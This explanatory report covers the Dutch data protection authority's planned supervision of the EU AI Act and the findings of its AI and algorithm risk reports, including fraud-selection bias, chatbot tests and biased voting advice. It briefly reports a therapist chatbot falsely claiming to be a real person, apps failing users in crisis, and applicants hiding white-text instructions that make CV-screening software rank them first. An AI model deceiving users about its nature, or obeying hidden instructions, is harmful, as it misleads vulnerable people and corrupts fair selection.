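| Transport and environment inspectorate | Critical infrastructure, recreational boats and cableways |
| AFM and the central bank (DNB) | AI in financial services, such as credit scores and insurance premiums |
| Food and consumer product safety authority | Toys, gas appliances and consumer machinery |
| Labour inspectorate | Lifts, pressure equipment and professional machinery |
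| Healthcare inspectorate | Medical devices |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court | AI in most courts |
| President of the Council of State's judicial division | AI in that division |

For public bodies, the AP would be by far the most important of the ten. If the probation service's OxRec tool is high-risk AI, as the justice inspectorate believes, the AP would probably supervise it as a law enforcement system, even though the inspectorate found the tool's errors. The ministry recognises that the AP will need sector knowledge for such cases and expects it to make agreements with the specialised supervisors.

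Within the AP, supervision under the AI Act would be independent of GDPR supervision and equal to it in status. One board member would be responsible for AI Act supervision, and decisions under the Act would require that member's consent. This should prevent the AP from treating every AI problem as a privacy problem, though the two departments may still disagree about the same system.

Coordination would become a joint task of the RDI and the AP. The RDI would be the national contact point, and both would promote a uniform reading of the Act, share good practice and help supervisors carry out joint investigations. The plan does not describe how they could settle a disagreement. In Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), members of D66 asked which instruments the two would get, and JA21 asked how they could enforce coordination and who would lead when powers overlap.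 Parliament had asked essentially the same question about the AP three years earlier. The VVD thought the cabinet had explained how it would spread supervision over ten bodies, but not why.

The AFM, one of the supervisors, assessed how the draft law would work in practice in its *Uitvoeringstoets verordening artificiële intelligentie* (June 2026). It is largely positive but objects to the division of powers between itself and the central bank, because it believes this would hinder effective supervision.

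### A late law and a later deadline

The AP will not have its new powers until the implementing law takes effect. Member states had to appoint their supervisors by 2 August 2025, but the Dutch government did not open the public consultation on the draft law until April 2026. It knowingly accepted the delay, saying it wanted to design the system carefully. After the consultation, the bill still had to go to the cabinet, the Council of State for advice, and both houses of parliament. The ministry also said it could submit the bill to parliament only once it had secured all the funding.

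The AI Act's obligations apply whether or not a country has appointed a supervisor. The bans on certain AI practices took effect in February 2025. The transparency duties followed on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission also began enforcement (Monterie, 2026, *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*). The Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, but leaves most other AI to national authorities. Until the Dutch law is in force, the AP can act against a prohibited system only if it also breaks another law the AP enforces, in practice usually the GDPR.

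The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which gives organisations and supervisors more time. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, according to a government summary in the records of the Tweede Kamer. *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the AP was telling organisations to prepare for December 2027, when some will have to carry out a mandatory test before they use high-risk AI. The postponement makes the delay in the Dutch law less harmful for high-risk systems, but it does not help with the bans and transparency duties, which already apply.

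Money is the other obstacle. In April 2026 the government had not yet decided whether supervisors would receive extra funds or have to shift money from existing work. Members of the left-wing party PRO said the new tasks would realistically cost considerably more, and feared that the AP would have to choose between them and its current duties. In September the national budget gave the AP €56.8 million for 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026 (Monterie, 2026, *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*). For now, the AP has to prepare for its largest new task in years on a smaller budget, though the government may still add money for the AI Act.

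On 17 November 2026, more than two years after the AI Act entered into force, members of parliament proposed an inventory of what supervision of the Act requires (El Boujdaini and Kathmann, 2026, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s*).

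## What have the AP's risk reports found, and what followed?

The AP publishes its risk report, the RAN, twice a year, and the sixth edition had come out by February 2026. A seventh was therefore due in the summer of 2026, but none seems to have appeared. The first edition had only "algorithm risks" in its title. Later editions added AI, and the most recent ones dropped "risks".

Besides the signals it collects, the directorate uses surveys, case studies and sometimes a test of its own, and it takes many figures from polls and academic studies. None of this measures how much harm algorithms do across the country, so readers can learn from a RAN that a problem exists and how it arises, but usually not how common it is. In the sixth edition of its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the AP writes that incidents often stay hidden, and that chatbots have probably affected more people's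 mental health than the known cases suggest. For trends in incidents, it relies on an OECD monitor that counts news reports, and such counts also rise when journalists write more about AI.

### Can councils control their municipality's algorithms?

In the first edition, the AP concluded that the Netherlands had to bring algorithms under control. In the second, from late 2023, it drew on a survey of supervisors and called for a national master plan. The government cited the first edition in a letter of 21 December 2023 about expanding the directorate (Tweede Kamer, 2023). But the government had planned the larger budget a year earlier, so the report probably gave it an extra argument for a decision it had already made.

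The third edition, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024), focuses more narrowly on whether elected politicians can control the AI that government uses. The AP studied municipalities because local and regional governments use most of the AI systems in the public sector. Its survey showed that municipal organisations had only a limited overview of their own systems. Without a complete list, a council can hardly know what to ask about. Council members also doubted whether they knew enough about AI, and only a few local audit offices had ever investigated it.

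The AP recommended national support for officials and councils, for instance through an "AI coordination centre" or centres of expertise. A year earlier, Parliament had voted down the WRR's proposal for a centre of the same name. The AP also wanted the government to consider registration by organisations in healthcare, education, social housing and public transport. These organisations provide essential services, but their use of AI is hard to see.

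In a February 2025 position paper for the Eerste Kamer, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) explained that algorithms increasingly take the place of officials' judgement in areas such as social services. Developers therefore make choices that used to belong to officials. The AP thought many of its conclusions also applied to regional and national government. That is plausible for politicians' knowledge of AI, but less so for auditing, since the national Court of Audit had just inventoried AI at 70 organisations.

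### How a random sample exposes hidden bias

The third edition also has a chapter on algorithms that select people for fraud checks. The AP advised organisations to consider checking some people at random as well. An invented example shows why. A benefits agency has 10,000 clients, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. Its algorithm selects 1,000 for a check, and the agency picks another 1,000 at random.

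| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Clients the algorithm selects | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong claims among them | 50 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Clients in the random sample | 800 | 200 |
| Wrong claims among them | 40 (5%) | 10 (5%) |

The random sample shows that wrong claims are equally common in both groups, at 5%, which means about 400 in group A and 100 in group B. The algorithm found 50 in each, so it catches one in eight wrong claims in group A and one in two in group B. The agency would miss this difference if it looked only at the clients its algorithm selected. Among those clients, inspectors find a wrong claim in 10% of cases in both groups, so the system seems fair. Group B even seems to cheat more, because it accounts for half of the wrong claims found but only a fifth of all clients.

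This also burdens honest clients. The algorithm sends inspectors to 450 of the 1,900 honest clients in group B (24%), compared with 450 of 7,600 in group A (6%). If the agency trained its next algorithm only on the cases it had selected, the new one could rate group B as riskier.

The sample also shows that the algorithm finds wrong claims twice as often as random selection would, so the agency can judge whether that gain is worth the unequal burden. Random checks can also turn up kinds of fraud the algorithm doesn't look for.

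But a sample has to be large to detect a small difference. With ten wrong claims among 200 people, the true rate in group B could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%. The agency also has to bother people it has no reason to suspect. And it needs to know who belongs to which group, which is difficult for ethnic origin because the GDPR restricts the use of such data.

In December 2024 the cabinet said it would act on the AP's advice about automated selection tools, according to a later letter on the Eerste Kamer's website. It is unclear whether any agency has started taking random samples as a result. The tax authority, which was at the centre of the benefits scandal, still lacked more basic safeguards in 2025. It uses more than a hundred selection models, for instance to pick tax returns for closer inspection. When the AP examined them under its GDPR powers, it found that the tax authority had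 based many selection criteria on general experience or had not recorded its reasons for them. Only a small share of the models had undergone a privacy assessment such as a DPIA, and for some nobody knew whether a person reviewed the outcome. The AP urged the tax authority to draw up an improvement plan and will monitor it for several years.

### What the AP's chatbot tests found

For the fourth edition, published in February 2025, the AP tested nine chatbot apps that offer friendship or help with mental health problems. According to the edition's summary, *In het kort* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the apps hardly ever referred users in a crisis to official sources of help. One chatbot, playing a therapist, claimed to be a "100% real live person". The test cannot show how many users come to harm, but it does show that people could download apps with these faults.

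The fifth edition, in summer 2025, covered AI meant to recognise emotions, for example from a caller's voice or a smartwatch. The AP's main objection, summarised in Security Management's *AP waarschuwt voor inzetten AI bij herkennen van emoties*, is that the technique relies on disputed assumptions about what emotions are and whether anyone can measure them, so more accurate software would not remove the objection.

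The AP then published a special edition about voting advice, just before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. For comparison, it used StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two Dutch websites that ask users for their opinion on about 30 statements and show which parties share their views. The AP used the statements on both websites to build profiles of fictitious voters, each matching the positions of one party. It asked the chatbots for the three best parties for each profile and checked whether the advice matched the party on which the profile was based.

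Press reports differ on the size of the test. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check* (2025) mentions 200 profiles for each party in parliament, which would make 3,000 for fifteen parties. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500. The difference may be because the AP made 100 profiles per party from each website.

The AP's press release *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. The test used equal numbers of profiles for fifteen parties, so perfect advice would have put these two first about 13% of the time. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. The chatbots almost never put the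 CDA, BBB, SGP or DENK first, even when a profile exactly matched one of those parties.

Joost van der Burgt, the AP's project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that language models are statistical machines. They match a left-wing or right-wing voter with a party on that side that "seems like a safe choice", and can fail to distinguish between parties with similar views. This explanation fits the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, which pollsters expected to become the two largest parties. It fits less well with the chatbots' surprisingly frequent recommendations of JA21, a young right-wing party with relatively little media coverage.

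The AP gave small and large parties the same number of profiles, so the 56% is not the share of Dutch voters who would get this advice. The AP also did not test whether anyone would follow it. Most people did not plan to ask AI for election advice. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) describes a survey in which 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 were likely to do so, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. Even so, a tool that almost never recommends the CDA to someone who agrees with the CDA on everything is unfit for giving voting advice.

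Chatbots can still be useful to voters. Jianlong Zhu, a doctoral researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that chatbots are good at explaining difficult terms in a voting test. In his research, participants without a university education were more likely to feel better informed afterwards. He advises people to ask chatbots about parties rather than for a recommendation. The AP also accepts that chatbots can make election information more accessible.

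The AP asked chatbot companies to block voting advice, much as they already block questions about making weapons. Companies had said that they were taking measures, but in February 2026 the AP wrote that these often did not work. It repeated its warning for the coming municipal elections.

### Job applicants and risks to whole systems

In the sixth edition, the AP follows a job application from the vacancy text to the selection of candidates and shows how small biases can add up. A recommendation system may show a technical job to men more often than to women with similar profiles. Software that scans CVs may then favour certain keywords, or give a lower score because a CV is in the wrong file format or lacks a LinkedIn link. Some systems reject people before anyone at the company has seen their application. Applicants have responded by hiding instructions in white text for the software to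 rank them first, and those who did noticed they got far more invitations.

Many of the AP's examples come from abroad, such as an Amazon recruitment tool that preferred men and a 2025 class action in the United States. The AP acknowledges that the public has only a limited overview of which employers use which systems. The chapter therefore explains convincingly how discrimination can arise, but gives little idea of how often it happens to Dutch applicants. The AP planned to improve that overview during 2026 and to check whether Dutch job platforms explain how their recommendations work, as EU law on online platforms requires.

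Another chapter covers systemic risks, meaning risks to society or a whole sector. One example is the 10 October 2025 crash on cryptocurrency exchanges, when about $7 billion disappeared in 40 minutes. Trading algorithms reacted to falling prices in the same way, and each sale pushed prices down further. The AP uses such cases to criticise the AI Act, which singles out general-purpose models as a systemic risk based on the computing power behind them. A trading algorithm needs little computing power, but it can still cause a chain reaction if many firms use similar ones.

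The AP is right that computing power is a poor measure of this kind of danger, but its solution is less concrete. It asks ministries and supervisors to work together to remove threats, make organisations more resilient and limit damage, and gives stress tests and emergency stops as examples. It does not estimate how likely any of its six scenarios is, so a ministry could not use the chapter to decide which to tackle first.

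### Nine pillars and four ratings

The AP also uses nine "pillars" to rate how well the Netherlands controls AI and algorithms. Each pillar gets one of four ratings: on course, needs attention, needs heightened attention, or progress insufficient.

| Pillar | Feb 2025 | Summer 2025 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip on the development of the technology | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
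| Understanding and control of new risks | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
| National AI ecosystem | Attention | Attention | On course |
| Public trust, attention and knowledge | On course | On course | On course |
| Frameworks and powers for supervision | On course | Attention | **Insufficient** |
| Usable standards for AI systems | **Insufficient** | Heightened attention | **Insufficient** |
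| Registration and transparency | Heightened attention | **Insufficient** | **Insufficient** |
| Insight into incidents and lessons from them | **Insufficient** | **Insufficient** | **Insufficient** |
| Governance, risk management and auditing | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |

Supervision fell furthest, from "on course" to "progress insufficient" within a year. The AP has an interest in this pillar because it would receive many of the new powers and much of the money, but the Dutch implementing law has in fact been delayed. There is also clear evidence for the low rating for standards. The EU needs about ten technical standards to make the AI Act workable, and in February 2026 only one was far enough along for a consultation that autumn.

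The AP has the most detailed figures on registration. Ministries found 370 algorithms when they listed them for the AI Act, but the ministries and their agencies had only 199 in the Algorithm Register in July 2025 and 232 by late November. The gap may be larger, since the two lists do not necessarily contain the same algorithms. Almost 20% of the algorithms registered or updated between June and December 2025 were for secure email or anonymising documents, while only 15% concerned core municipal tasks in social services and care. The AP welcomed some more significant entries, including the police's facial recognition system and a tool that predicts reoffending by young sex offenders.

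Other ratings are harder to explain. The AP rates public trust, attention and knowledge as "on course" while writing that trust "remains fragile". In the third edition, it cited a 2024 Ipsos poll in which 36% of Dutch people thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, the lowest score of 32 countries. The AP briefly explains each rating, but its notes to the table set no thresholds, such as how many algorithms organisations must register to reach "on course". It also writes that AI places higher demands on control every year. A pillar's rating can therefore drop even if nothing gets worse, as registration's did in 2025 while the register was growing. The ratings are best read as the AP's informed judgement of whether the country is keeping up.

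### What the government did with the advice

The government replied to the fourth edition six months after publication, at the request of a committee of the Tweede Kamer. In a letter of 21 August 2025, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025) called the reports a good gauge and agreed with most of what the AP had written. It promised to take account of European standards in its handbook on algorithms and pointed to AI training for civil servants. Most of these plans fitted work already under way.

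The ministry repeated an existing agreement that central government would register its high-risk systems by the end of 2025, and said it was exploring whether to make registration compulsory. It also promised to inform parliament that autumn about the supervision of the AI Act.

The ministry's reply on chatbots was weaker. The AP had asked for more research into their use as therapists, and the ministry answered that nobody was currently studying this specifically. It referred to the AI Act's transparency rules, which can help when a chatbot is presented as human, but not when it fails to refer a suicidal user to a helpline. The ministry also announced nothing to improve insight into incidents, although the AP had just given that pillar its lowest rating.

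Some of the promises led to little. State secretary van Marum (2025) later wrote that the government now reports each year on how central government is filling the register. But according to the AP, the cabinet ended its study of compulsory registration by just listing what it was already doing. A consultation on algorithmic decisions and administrative law also ended without concrete steps. The government's new guidelines for parents recommend a minimum age of 15 for social media, but the AP pointed out in February 2026 that they leave out chatbots and companion apps.

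In the sixth edition, the AP asked the next cabinet for a quick implementing law with lasting funding for supervision, continued attention to responsible use of AI by government, and a registration duty in the coalition agreement. There is no known cabinet reply to this edition. In April 2026, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026) presented its plan for supervising the AI Act, about half a year later than promised. The plan was already in preparation before the AP's appeal, so it is hard to attribute it to the RAN.

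The delay has also affected a planned "sandbox", where supervisors would help developers apply the AI Act. In the fifth edition, the AP still expected the sandbox to start by August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Netherlands regulatory sandbox to launch by 2026 as EU clarifies AI rules*. Six months later, the AP warned that the sandbox could not start without the implementing law and adequate funding.
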